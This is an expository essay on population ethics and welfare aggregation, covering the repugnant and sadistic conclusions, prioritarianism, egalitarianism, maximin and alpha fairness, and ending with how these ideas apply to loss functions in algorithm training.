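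Frey describes a similar worry about killing. If killing is wrong because of its bad effects on other people, that reason doesn't apply to a killing that has no such effects, and there may be a reason in favour if others benefit. Hare answers that people should be extremely reluctant to override a right, and should feel bad even when they are justified in doing so. That is sensible advice for officials who tend to underestimate a minority's losses. But people also choose the rules by estimating welfare, and a prejudiced majority may underestimate those losses when choosing them.

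Some rights seem to be about more than good results. In an essay that Nino reprints, Scanlon imagines a drought in which each household may take one bucket of water a day. A man called Dudley knows some water will be left over and takes extra for the flowers in the public garden. If the rule is only a means of using water well, nobody has grounds for complaint. Scanlon suggests that such a rule may also give everyone a fair share of control, which would be a reason for Dudley to consult the others first. He reasons similarly about religious freedom. Even if a majority desperately wants everyone to follow its practices and the minority hardly cares about religion, he thinks this difference in intensity is irrelevant to the minority's rights. Scanlon still judges rights by their consequences, but he does not only add up welfare, because he counts fairness and equality as valuable in themselves.

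In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill recognises a right to equal treatment, "except when some recognized social expediency requires the reverse". Utilitarians can fairly reply that no right, whatever its philosophical basis, is secure in practice unless people are willing to uphold it. But the basis matters when the majority's figures are correct. If the majority's gain of 900 units comes entirely from having more space, and the minority's loss of 800 already includes its fear and humiliation, a utilitarian has to find some further loss or accept the exclusion.

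## Many people at low utility

Total utilitarianism also faces an objection that, unlike the cases so far, does not require some people to lose so that others can gain. When a choice affects how many people will exist, a huge population can have the greatest total welfare even if every life in it is barely worth living.

### From Sidgwick to the repugnant conclusion

Sidgwick came close to this conclusion in *Methods of Ethics*, where he argued that population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, is at its highest. This rule allows the average to fall to any level above zero if the population grows enough. He thought many earlier utilitarians had overlooked the difference between total and average happiness. He admitted that such an exact rule looks absurd to common sense, but he didn't think the roughness of real calculations was a reason to give up the correct standard.

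Total utilitarianism implies that, however good the lives of ten billion people may be, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. Parfit worked this out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the repugnant conclusion. Suppose population A has 10 billion people at a utility of 80, for a total of 800 billion, and population Z has 1 trillion people at a utility of 1, for a total of 1,000 billion. Z ranks higher because its total is larger. If each person in Z had a utility of only 0.01, Z would still rank higher if it had more than 80 trillion people.

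In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagines the people in Z as free of pain but with little to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". He calls Z another utility monster, but one that people can imagine by picturing one drab life and then supposing that there are very many like it. He concedes that limited resources would prevent anyone from producing Z, but he thinks a theory is open to objection if it implies that we should regret this.

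### The mere addition argument

Parfit also reached the repugnant conclusion from premises that many non-utilitarians accept, so rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid it. His argument compares A with two other populations, whose figures here are illustrative.

| Population | People and utility | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 80 and 10 billion at 50 | 1,300 billion | 65 |
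| B | 20 billion at 66 | 1,320 billion | 66 |

Parfit sets the story before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A+, one group lives in Europe, Asia and Africa, and a worse-off group lives in the Americas. In A, the Americas are empty. The argument then has three steps:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have lives well worth living, their existence harms nobody, and no injustice caused the inequality.
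2. B is better than A+. The same 20 billion people exist in both. The worse-off half gains 16 each and the better-off half loses 14 each, so the total is higher and everyone is equal.
3. B is therefore not worse than A, although everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

The same steps lead from B to a population twice as large at a lower level of utility, and they can be repeated. If utility falls by the same proportion each time, everyone's utility is below 1 after 23 rounds.

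One objection is that the original group ends up worse off, so the extra people were bad for it. Parfit answers by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world and never changed. Most of us would deny that it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, but anyone who thinks the inequality makes A+ worse than A has to accept it. Parfit makes that conclusion harder to accept by imagining that the second group belongs to the same society and is worse off only because its members are deaf.

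The argument also has a gap if A and A+ are too different to compare precisely. A+ could then be "not worse" than A without being at least as good, and B could be better than A+ but still worse than A. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) closes the gap by making the original people better off when the others arrive. With the figures above, the first step raises the 10 billion people from 80 to 81 and adds 990 billion people at 0.1. This is better for the original people, and the new people are glad to exist. The second step puts all 1 trillion people at 1, which raises the total from 909 billion to 1,000 billion and makes everyone equal. Only two steps are therefore needed to show that Z is better than A.

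Huemer's second step takes 80 from each member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and gives 0.9 to each of the others. A critic who thinks that small gains can never justify a large loss to a few people can reject this step. That objection does not work against Parfit's version, where as many people gain as lose in each round, and those who gain start out worse off and each gain more than the others each lose. Pairwise comparison, which ruled out the uneven policy, would favor every one of these transfers, so a critic who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion needs another objection.

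Parfit himself suggested that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, disappear on the way to Z, and that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for their loss. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him. Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, and other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, so it is hard to say where the irreplaceable loss occurs.

### Problems with the average

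Average utilitarianism ranks A above Z and blocks the mere addition argument at its first step, since A+ has a lower average than A. But it can also imply that adding bad lives is better than adding good ones. Suppose 1,000 people are at 50, and a government can add either 1,000 people at 40 or 50 people at −20, whose lives are worse than nothing. The average falls to 45 in the first case and to about 46.7 in the second, so adding the 50 miserable people is better on the average view. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an even stranger case. If the only person in the world were in agony, the average view implies that adding a million people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

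The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people it cannot affect. A child who will have a utility of 50 raises the average if past generations were miserable and lowers it if they were very happy. Huemer quotes Parfit's complaint that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Parfit adds that, on the average view, it could be best if only the Norwegians, the best-off nation, had children in future.

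Denying that any life is worse than nothing would avoid the sadistic conclusion, but it would not solve the problem raised in *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023). Suppose a coin toss decides whether Dana will live alone or with nine other people. A gamble would give her 1 unit if she is alone and take away 2 if she is not, with no effect on anyone else. The gamble is bad for Dana, but it increases the expected average, because it raises the average by 1 if she is alone and lowers it by only 0.2 if she is not.

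Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that the average view does not even avoid the repugnant conclusion. Their argument, like the one in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), relies on a background population that the choice does not affect, such as everyone who has already died. Suppose that 10 trillion people have lived, with an average utility of 0. Adding the 10 billion people at 80 raises the average to 0.080, and adding the trillion people at 1 raises it to 0.091, so adding the trillion is now better on the average view.

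If the background has N people with an average of m, adding k people at utility u changes the average by

k(u − m) / (N + k)

When N is very large compared with k, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the view ranks additions by k(u − m). This is again a sum of the new people's utilities, with m subtracted from each. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that many other non-additive views also come to agree with some additive view when the background population is large enough.

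The average view can even do worse than total utilitarianism. If the background average is −1, adding a trillion people at exactly 0 produces an average of −0.909, while adding the 10 billion people at 80 produces −0.919. The average view therefore ranks the trillion neutral lives above the 10 billion excellent ones, and total utilitarianism reverses that ranking.

Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, replies that the repugnant conclusion is not necessarily counterintuitive when there is a background population. This is fair for the trillion people at 1, who are the better option on the average view only if the background average is below about 0.2. It is less convincing for the trillion people at 0, who neither benefit from existing nor help those who are suffering.

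Other alternatives have similar problems. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from each person's utility before adding. With a critical level of 2, A scores 780 billion and Z scores −1,000 billion, so A is better. But 10 billion people in torment at −80 score −820 billion, so that population also ranks above Z, where every life is slightly good. Variable-value theories give extra lives less weight as the population grows. For large populations, they rank outcomes much as the average view does, and most versions share its problems.

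### Arrhenius's impossibility results

In 2000, Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying a few other conditions that are hard to give up. Sakamoto gives a short proof of a related result. Sakamoto assumes that an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total, that an equal population is better if everyone in it has more, and that the ranking doesn't jump when utilities change slightly. The proof also relies on the assumption that large enough gains to everyone else can make up for adding one person with utility 0.

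In A, 10 billion people are at 80. If we add one person at 0, we can make up for it by raising the others far enough, say to 100. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, adding one person just above 0 must be at least as good as adding many just below it, and adding many just above 0 must be at least as good as adding one just below it. As these small amounts shrink to nothing, adding many people at 0 becomes exactly as good as adding one. We can therefore add enough people at 0 to bring the population to 2 trillion. Sharing the total equally gives everyone 0.5 and is no worse, and raising everyone to 1 is better. So 2 trillion people at 1 are better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion.

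Sakamoto shows that dropping one of the conditions allows rules that avoid both conclusions, but considers these rules unacceptable. Under one, adding a single person at 0 can ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people. Under another, one person slightly below 0 outweighs any amount of happiness.

These proofs allow populations to grow without limit. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) prove in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* that some rankings satisfy bounded versions of all the conditions. A government that will never choose among populations of trillions may therefore be able to use a consistent rule, even though no rule works for every imaginable case.

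### Whether a theory has to avoid the conclusion

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Broome, Greaves and Ng, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They cite Parfit, who wrote in 2017 that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

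The signatories have different reasons. Some consider the impossibility theorems good arguments for accepting the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context. Several, like Huemer, distrust the intuition that Z is worse. Huemer suggests that people imagine living in each world and prefer A for themselves, which ignores how many more people would get to live in Z. People are also bad at adding up small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick after fifty folds, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. And when we try to picture a slightly good life, we may picture a slightly bad one instead.

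Difficulty imagining large numbers cannot fully explain why people reject the larger total. Sakamoto compares ten people at utility 10, who have decent lives, with 101 people at utility 1, who barely survive in poverty. The second group's total is higher by 1, but many readers will still prefer the first group, even though 101 people are easy to imagine. Huemer's point about low-quality lives is more useful here, since we may think that someone barely surviving in poverty has a utility below zero.

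The statement has not ended the disagreement. Sakamoto continues to study whether a theory can avoid the conclusion, without taking a position on whether it should. In January 2026, the economist John Quiggin traced the whole problem to Sidgwick's rule and proposed abandoning the rule. He argues that the classical utilitarians cared about existing people and the children who would actually be born, not about hypothetical extra people. On this view, parents deciding whether to have a child should give full weight to the child's welfare if the child is born, but they owe nothing to a child they do not have.

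Chris Bertram, replying to Quiggin online, objects that policies affect who is born, so no clear line separates actual future children from hypothetical ones. He thinks it is ad hoc to restrict utilitarianism just to avoid absurd results, and would reject the theory instead. Quiggin answers that any ethical theory with unlimited scope will run into impossibility results. Even if he is right, restricting utilitarianism to given populations leaves a government without guidance on whether to encourage larger families.

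### When the same people exist in every option

Z has a larger total than A because it has a hundred times as many people. The objection about losses to a minority is different because the population is fixed, so the extra utility has to come from gains to people who exist in every option. If 900 of the 1,000 people in the running example fell from 50 to 10, the other 100 would have to average more than 410 for the total to exceed the even policy's 50,000. If all 1,000 people were at 1, the total would be only 1,000, and no people could be added to make up the difference.

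Average and total utilitarianism rank the outcomes the same way here, so adopting the average view to avoid Z does not help the 900 people at utility 10.

*Governance of responsible research and innovation* confuses the two objections. It compares four options for the same three stakeholders and warns that adding up their welfare can produce a "repugnant conclusion effect". The option with the highest total scores −1.914, just ahead of another at −1.917. The higher-scoring option leaves one stakeholder at −2.80 instead of −1.05, a loss offset mainly by a second stakeholder's rise from −0.51 to 1.03. That loss is a reasonable concern, but the number of stakeholders never changes, so choosing by average welfare would give the same result.

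Most decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment also leave the population fixed. If a bank approves 450 of 1,000 applicants, the 550 it rejects still exist, and their losses belong in the total. An employer that interviews 100 people and hires one does not create or remove anyone. Even a hospital that cannot save every patient faces a fixed population if utility measures how well a whole life goes. If a patient's lifetime utility would be 60 with treatment and 40 without it, and the patient dies untreated, that life still adds 40 to the total.

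Loan decisions can indirectly affect who is born, for example when a couple with a new mortgage decides to have a child. In principle, a complete calculation would include these effects. But a rejected applicant is not complaining about them, and the repugnant conclusion does not explain what is wrong with the rejection.

### When the population changes

The repugnant conclusion is relevant when a policy changes how many people are born, as family benefits, access to contraception and funding for fertility treatment can. Total and average utilitarianism may still agree in these cases. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived at an average utility of 20, and that the future could contain either 10 billion people at 60 or 20 billion at 55. The larger future has a higher total and also a higher average across all of history (25.8 against 23.6). Budolfson and Spears expect the two views to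 agree on climate policy too, because both already favour cutting emissions as fast as politically feasible.

Changing who is born does not raise the repugnant conclusion if the number of people stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a woman who can conceive now and have a child with a disability, or wait a few months and have a different child without one. She has one child either way, so total and average utility rank the options alike. The same is true of choosing between two embryos. *Affecting future individuals*, which concerns germline genome editing, rejects a total-maximising account of harm partly because that account leads to the repugnant conclusion and seems to create a duty to reproduce. This is an objection to the general principle, but editing one embryo does not itself involve a choice between a small population and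 a large one.

An organisation can produce a similar result on paper by changing whose welfare it counts. Suppose a health plan has 1,000 members with a welfare level of 50, and another 1,000 people outside it are at 40. If the plan enrols the outsiders and spreads its services so thinly that everyone falls to 30, its members' total rises from 50,000 to 60,000. But everyone is worse off, and the total for all 2,000 people has fallen from 90,000 to 60,000.

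An average over members can mislead in the opposite direction. If an agency responsible for the 1,000 people under the uneven policy removed the 100 people at utility 10 from its records, its average would rise from 51.4 to 56, though no one would be better off. The average can also rise when users leave a service that works badly for them. Parfit points out that a worst-off group never having existed is very different from that group being better off. The 100 people do exist, so the agency should keep counting them whether or not it still serves them.

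## Welfare measures that give the worse off more weight

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one score for the whole outcome. Several of these functions use the same information as total utilitarianism but give more weight to people with low utility. Most of them favour the even policy, but anyone who adopts one has to decide how much total welfare to give up to help the worse off.

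### Prioritarianism

For prioritarians, who hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, the value of an outcome is

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

where f is an increasing, concave function, meaning that it rises with utility but more and more slowly. The square root is a simple choice. Raising someone from 10 to 11 then adds 0.154 to the score, while raising someone from 56 to 57 adds only 0.067. With this curve, the even policy again ranks slightly higher, by 7,071 to 7,051.

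The function f represents how much a benefit of a given size matters morally. Its curve looks like the one for diminishing marginal utility, but that curve describes how much good an extra dollar does.

A person's weight depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. A large enough benefit to the better off can still outweigh a benefit to the worse off. For example, if each member of the majority gained 6.5 instead of 6, the sum of square roots would favour the uneven policy.

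### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarians, in the sense Parfit discusses, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Hardly anyone cares only about equality, since that would make everyone at 10 as good as everyone at 50. Most egalitarians also value welfare, and a simple formula for their view is

W = average utility − λ × average gap

where the average gap is the expected difference in utility between two people picked at random, and λ is the weight on equality. The average gap is 0 under the even policy and 8.28 under the uneven one. The even policy is better if λ is above about 0.17.

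If a disaster lowers the 900 people at 56 to 10, nobody gains, but the inequality is gone. An egalitarian therefore has to say that the outcome is in one way better. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. In one of his examples, some people are blind, and an egalitarian has to say that blinding everyone else would be in one way an improvement.

Many egalitarians answer that levelling down is still worse overall. In the formula above, the disaster makes things worse unless λ is more than 5. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that this misses the point, because a theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about what makes outcomes better. *Some Questions for Egalitarians*, by Clayton and Williams, summarises a bolder answer from Larry Temkin. Temkin argues that an outcome can be better in some way without being better for anyone, since many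 people think it is good for wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve even if nobody benefits. Parfit accepts this about punishment but finds it hard to believe that shared misfortune is in any way good. He considers the levelling-down objection forceful but not decisive.

Other egalitarians avoid the objection by saying that inequality is unjust only when someone is responsible for it. This weakens their case for correcting natural misfortune. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally among the recipients. On this view, we may have no reason to redistribute them. Likewise, if the minority in the running example were at 10 because of an inherited disease, we might have no reason to redistribute resources to them.

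An egalitarian with a moderate λ would never choose the disaster, so the objection matters less to an official than to a philosopher. But prioritarians can defend the minority without seeing anything good in the disaster, because on their view lowering the majority to 10 reduces the sum of square roots and is not an improvement in any respect.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin, which selects the even policy, takes the lowest utility as the value of the outcome:

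W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Suppose the government had adopted the uneven policy, leaving 100 people at 10, and could now raise 99 of them to 50 without making anyone worse off. Under maximin, this would be no improvement, because one person would still be at 10. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off person in each outcome, then the third, and so on. It ranks the change as an improvement because the second worst-off person would be at 50 instead of 10.

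Neither rule considers the size of gains and losses. Sen points out that leximin ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. He also examined a milder rule that gives one worse-off person priority over one better-off person, but not necessarily over several, and proved that under two standard conditions it implies full leximin.

To see why, suppose one person is at 10 and 900 people are at 56. Taking 45 units from one of the 900 and giving the worst-off person 0.001 affects only two people, so the milder rule approves. Once this has been repeated with each of the others, 900 people have fallen to 11 to raise one person to 10.9. If each step is an improvement, the whole series is too.

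Harsanyi (1975) rejects maximin because of such results in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagines a society of two people with spare resources that cannot be divided between them. The society can teach advanced mathematics to one, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give the other, who has a severe intellectual disability, training that would bring only slight satisfaction. Maximin requires the training, however many talented students would have to go without an education. In the running example, maximin ranks 100 people at 10.01 and 900 at 11 above the uneven policy, although total welfare would fall from 51,400 to about 10,900.

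Harsanyi's medical example is less convincing. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with the drug. Harsanyi says that maximin favours the cancer patient. But if utility measures whole lives, and both lives have gone equally well so far, the untreated patient dies with the same lifetime utility whichever one the doctor treats. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, and leximin gives the drug to the patient who can recover. Either rule favours the cancer patient only if that patient's life has gone worse so far.

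### What Rawls proposed

Harsanyi was criticising Rawls, whose difference principle is the best-known relative of maximin. Rawls replied that maximin was a "macro not a micro principle", unsuitable for deciding how a doctor should treat patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi answered that one can restate the examples for hundreds of thousands of patients or students, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change. This is a good answer if "macro" only means large, but Rawls was concerned specifically with the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions.

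The difference principle is also only one part of Rawls's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, come first, and no economic gain can justify giving them up. Fair equality of opportunity comes second and requires that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever their social background. The difference principle comes last and requires that social and economic inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

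The encyclopedia compares several economies by the average lifetime income of three groups. In one, everyone has 10,000. In another, the groups have 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000, and in a third they have 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Under the difference principle, the second is best because its poorest group has a higher income than the poorest group in any other. The principle therefore allows considerable inequality where higher pay encourages people to train or work harder and the poorest benefit.

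These figures are incomes because Rawls measures advantage by primary goods rather than utility. Primary goods are things people need whatever their aims in life, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Sen objects that this measure ignores differences in what people can do with the same goods. In Sen's example of the disabled person, maximin over utilities gives that person 80 of the 100 units, while the difference principle gives them neither more nor less because of the disability.

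Writers on algorithms often use "Rawlsian" to mean maximin over utilities. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker 2022), for example, presents the smallest utility as a welfare function based on the difference principle. The label can mislead because Rawls's principles protect basic liberties and compare primary goods, not utilities. If the minority in the running example fell to 10 because it lost the right to vote, Rawls would reject the uneven policy before comparing anyone's income. The minority would have no complaint under the difference principle if it fell to 10 but kept the same primary goods.

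Maximin as a standard of fairness is also confused with maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Harsanyi ridicules the rule because someone who always avoided the worst possible result could never cross a street. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that the two are very different and gives reasons for the standard of fairness that do not depend on the rule. The street-crossing argument does not challenge those reasons, though Harsanyi's example of the mathematics student still does.

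### Sufficiency

Another approach is to give priority only to people who do not have enough. If T is the threshold for a sufficient level of welfare, one can score an outcome by how far people fall short of it:

W = −(total shortfall below T)

With the threshold T at 40, the even policy has no shortfall and the uneven policy has a total shortfall of 3,000, so the even policy is better. With T at 55, all 1,000 people under the even policy fall short by 5, for a total of 5,000, while 100 people under the uneven policy fall short by 45, for a total of 4,500, so the uneven policy is better. The ranking changes when T is about 54.4. Counting the people below the threshold, instead of adding up their shortfalls, would make the ranking even more sensitive to T, since with T at 51 all 1,000 people fall short under the even policy and only 100 under the uneven one.

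A threshold is appealing partly because priority seems to matter less among people who are all doing well. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that prioritarianism can put small benefits to people who are already well off ahead of substantial benefits to others. The seriousness of this problem depends on the curve used to weight utility. If the measure adds up the square roots of people's utilities, a unit of utility for someone at 80 counts only 6% more than a unit for someone at 90.

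A threshold creates its own odd priorities. If T is 40, raising one person from 39.9 to 40 takes priority over raising any number of people from 40 to 80. Giving some weight to gains above the threshold softens this, but the result is close to prioritarianism, with the weight dropping sharply at the threshold.

### From the sum to maximin

The Nash product, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies utilities instead of adding them:

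W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

If we multiply people's utilities instead of adding them, the result depends on the proportion by which each person gains or loses. Compared with the even policy, which gives everyone a utility of 50, the uneven policy raises 900 people's utilities by 12% and lowers 100 people's by 80%. The product is the same as if everyone had 47.1, so the even policy is better by this measure.

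The sum, the Nash product and maximin all belong to one family, called alpha fairness. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, who use it to judge how many people to select from different groups, give the formula as

W = (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α), if α is not 1

W = log u₁ + … + log uₙ, if α = 1

where α is zero or any positive number. When α is 0, this is the ordinary sum. When α is 0.5, it is twice the sum of square roots, which ranks outcomes in the same way as the sum itself. When α is 1, it ranks them in the same way as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the lowest utility dominates and the ranking approaches maximin. Every member of the family with α above 0 is a form of prioritarianism.

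In the running example, the uneven policy ranks higher when α is below about 0.43, and the even policy ranks higher when it is above that. The table shows what different values of α imply.

| α | Value of a unit for someone at 10, compared with someone at 50 | Gain per head to the majority that offsets the minority's fall from 50 to 10 | Equal level for everyone that is as good as the uneven policy |
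|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 4.4 | 51.4 |
| 0.5 (square roots) | 2.2 | 6.3 | 49.7 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 5 | 9.8 | 47.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 38.4 |
| Without limit (maximin) | Without limit | No gain is enough | 10 |

The last column shows how much total welfare one may give up for the worse off. Someone who chooses an α of 1 would accept a welfare level of 47.1 for everyone in place of the uneven policy, giving up about 8% of total welfare to have the rest spread equally. At an α of 2, the figure is about 25%. The even policy reduces total welfare by only 2.7%, so a fairly low α is enough to favour it.

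Even a finite α can make some losses impossible to outweigh. When α is above 1, a person's score can rise by only a limited amount, however much utility they gain. Above about 2.43, no gain to the 900 people can outweigh the loss to the other 100, who fall from 50 to 10. Someone who rejects maximin because it ignores the size of gains therefore has reason to doubt an α of 3 as well.

A low α may also give the worse off too little weight in other cases. In Sen's example, the sum of square roots raises the disabled person's income from 20 to only 39 of the 100 units. The two people get equal incomes when α is 1, and the disabled person gets more only when α is above 1.

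The Nash product has a practical advantage when officials cannot compare the size of one group's utilities with another's. In the running example, doubling all of the minority's figures reverses the ranking of the two totals, but it multiplies both Nash products by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. However, the Nash product requires a meaningful zero even when the population is fixed. Chen and colleagues note that alpha fairness needs positive utilities and suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if necessary. This can change the ranking, since the uneven policy has the higher Nash product if we add 100 to every figure in the example. In Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each party would have without an agreement, but there is no equally definite zero for a government's policies.

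### Gambles that everyone prefers

Prioritarians may also reject a gamble that everyone affected prefers. Suppose a single draw has a 90% chance of leaving all 1,000 people at a welfare of 56 and a 10% chance of leaving them all at 10. Each person's expected welfare is 51.4, so each, if neutral about risk, prefers the gamble to a certain 50. But the expected sum of square roots is 7,051 for the gamble and 7,071 for the certain outcome, so a prioritarian who uses square roots refuses the gamble on everyone's behalf. Inequality cannot be the reason, because everyone ends up equally well off either way.

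Parfit credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first pointing out this conflict. Parfit answers with the case of two men, Tom and Ted. One has a welfare level of 10 and the other 80, but we do not know which is which. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. The second option gives each man a higher expected welfare, 50.5 instead of 50. Parfit would still help the worse-off man, because we know that the second option would be worse for the man who most needs help.

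This is persuasive for Tom and Ted, where one man's gain would come at the other's expense. It is less persuasive for the single draw, where nobody gains from anyone else's bad luck. Parfit does consider a version in which Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80, and again prefers to help them if they are badly off. He adds that egalitarians should agree, because at 10 the two men would be worse off than most other people, who are at 50. That reason does not apply to the single draw, where there are no such other people.

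A prioritarian can accept the gamble by applying the curve to each person's expected welfare instead of to the final result. The gamble then scores 1,000 × √51.4, or about 7,169, and beats the even policy. But a lottery to choose which 100 people end up at 10 gets the same score, even though every possible result is worse than the even policy. An official using this method would approve the lottery, then want to cancel it once the names were drawn. Prioritarians therefore have to either override what everyone prefers in advance or approve some lotteries knowing they will regret the result.

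### Choosing a curve

No argument so far has settled the value of α. Parfit admits that the Priority View does not specify how much extra weight the worse off should get, and that we "must simply use our judgement". Utilitarians can object that choosing α by judgement allows people to reach whatever conclusion they like.

Judgements about particular cases narrow the range of α. Parfit describes a world whose two halves are unaware of each other, and compares having half the people at 100 and half at 200 with having everyone at 140. Someone who thinks the equal world is better because the worse off have priority needs an α above about 1.17. If the same person thinks some gain to the 900 could justify the minority's fall in the running example, α must be below about 2.43. That still leaves a wide range, and other people will judge the cases differently. But choosing an α of 0 is also a moral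 judgement, since the facts about how well people's lives go do not require us to count every unit equally.

Chen and Hooker discuss a function whose parameter may be easier to interpret. It gives special priority to anyone whose utility is within a distance Δ of the lowest. The function is the ordinary sum when Δ is 0 and maximin when Δ is large enough. In the running example, it ranks the even policy higher for any Δ above about 1.6, which might surprise an official who thought of 2 units as a narrow margin. The function also ignores differences among people within the margin. With a Δ of 50, the uneven policy scores the same as an outcome with everyone at 10, so the 46 extra units that each member of the majority receives add nothing to the score.

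Some critics doubt that a curve over utilities makes sense. They ask why, if helping a badly off person improves the outcome more, we shouldn't just say that the person receives a larger benefit. Parfit answers that egalitarians also need to distinguish the size of a benefit from its contribution to the outcome, since otherwise nobody could disagree with utilitarians about distribution. An official who adopts a curve therefore has to measure welfare before applying it. If a survey has already scored a loss from 50 to 10 as especially severe because the people affected are badly off, taking square roots counts the same concern twice.

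## Algorithms trained to minimise average error

Most predictive algorithms learn by a calculation much like total utilitarianism's, except that it adds up errors instead of welfare. For each person in the training data, a number called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Training adjusts the algorithm to make the average loss as small as possible, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

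### Average loss as a utilitarian sum

If ℓᵢ is the loss on person i, ordinary training minimises

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that minimising average error, or loss, is a utilitarian objective if each person's loss is their disutility, the amount by which the prediction lowers their welfare. Because the data contain a fixed number of people, minimising the average also minimises total disutility, and so maximises total utility.

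The same average can be written group by group:

average loss = (majority's share × majority's average loss) + (minority's share × minority's average loss)

With 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, lowering the majority's average loss by 1 reduces the overall average loss as much as lowering the minority's by 9.

Suppose an algorithm has to make the same prediction for all 1,000 people, and the true value is 0 for the majority and 10 for the minority. The table compares three predictions. The last column uses the distance between prediction and truth instead of its square.

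| Prediction | Squared error for the majority | Squared error for the minority | Average squared error | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |

Average squared error is lowest at a prediction of 1, the average of the true values. A designer who wanted to minimise the worse-served group's error would choose 5. This cuts the minority's error from 81 to 25 but almost triples the average error.

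The choice of loss matters as much as the choice between sum and maximin. If each person's harm is proportional to the distance between the prediction and their true value, predicting 0, the majority's value, minimises total harm, and the minority has no influence on the prediction until it is half the population. A designer who uses squared error when harm is proportional to distance already gives extra weight to people with large errors, much as a prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off by applying a concave function to utilities.

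The two groups compete only because they have to share a prediction. An algorithm that could tell them apart would predict 0 for one and 10 for the other, with no error for either. Sometimes the data lack the information to do this, or the model is too simple to use it. The law can also prevent it. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) notes that using protected attributes to make predictions is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance.

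### Accuracy and welfare

Rigobon assumes that loss measures disutility, but acknowledges that a utilitarian need not accept this. The hardest part of applying utilitarianism to an algorithm is finding a measure of harm that applies equally to everyone, which he says is far beyond the scope of his paper.

Errors that count equally in training can do unequal harm. In the earlier loan example, a rejected majority applicant loses 2 units of utility and a rejected minority applicant loses 30. If the bank trains its algorithm for accuracy, wrongly rejecting either applicant counts as one error.

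The loss function may also measure harm to someone other than the people the algorithm assesses. Suppose the bank trains its algorithm on its own costs, counting 5 for each default and 1 for each good customer it turns away. The algorithm then minimises the total harm to the bank, and the applicants' welfare counts only where it affects profits. A correct prediction can also harm the person it is about. If a court detains a defendant because of an accurate forecast, the defendant is worse off than if the forecast had wrongly favoured release, although a potential victim may be better off.

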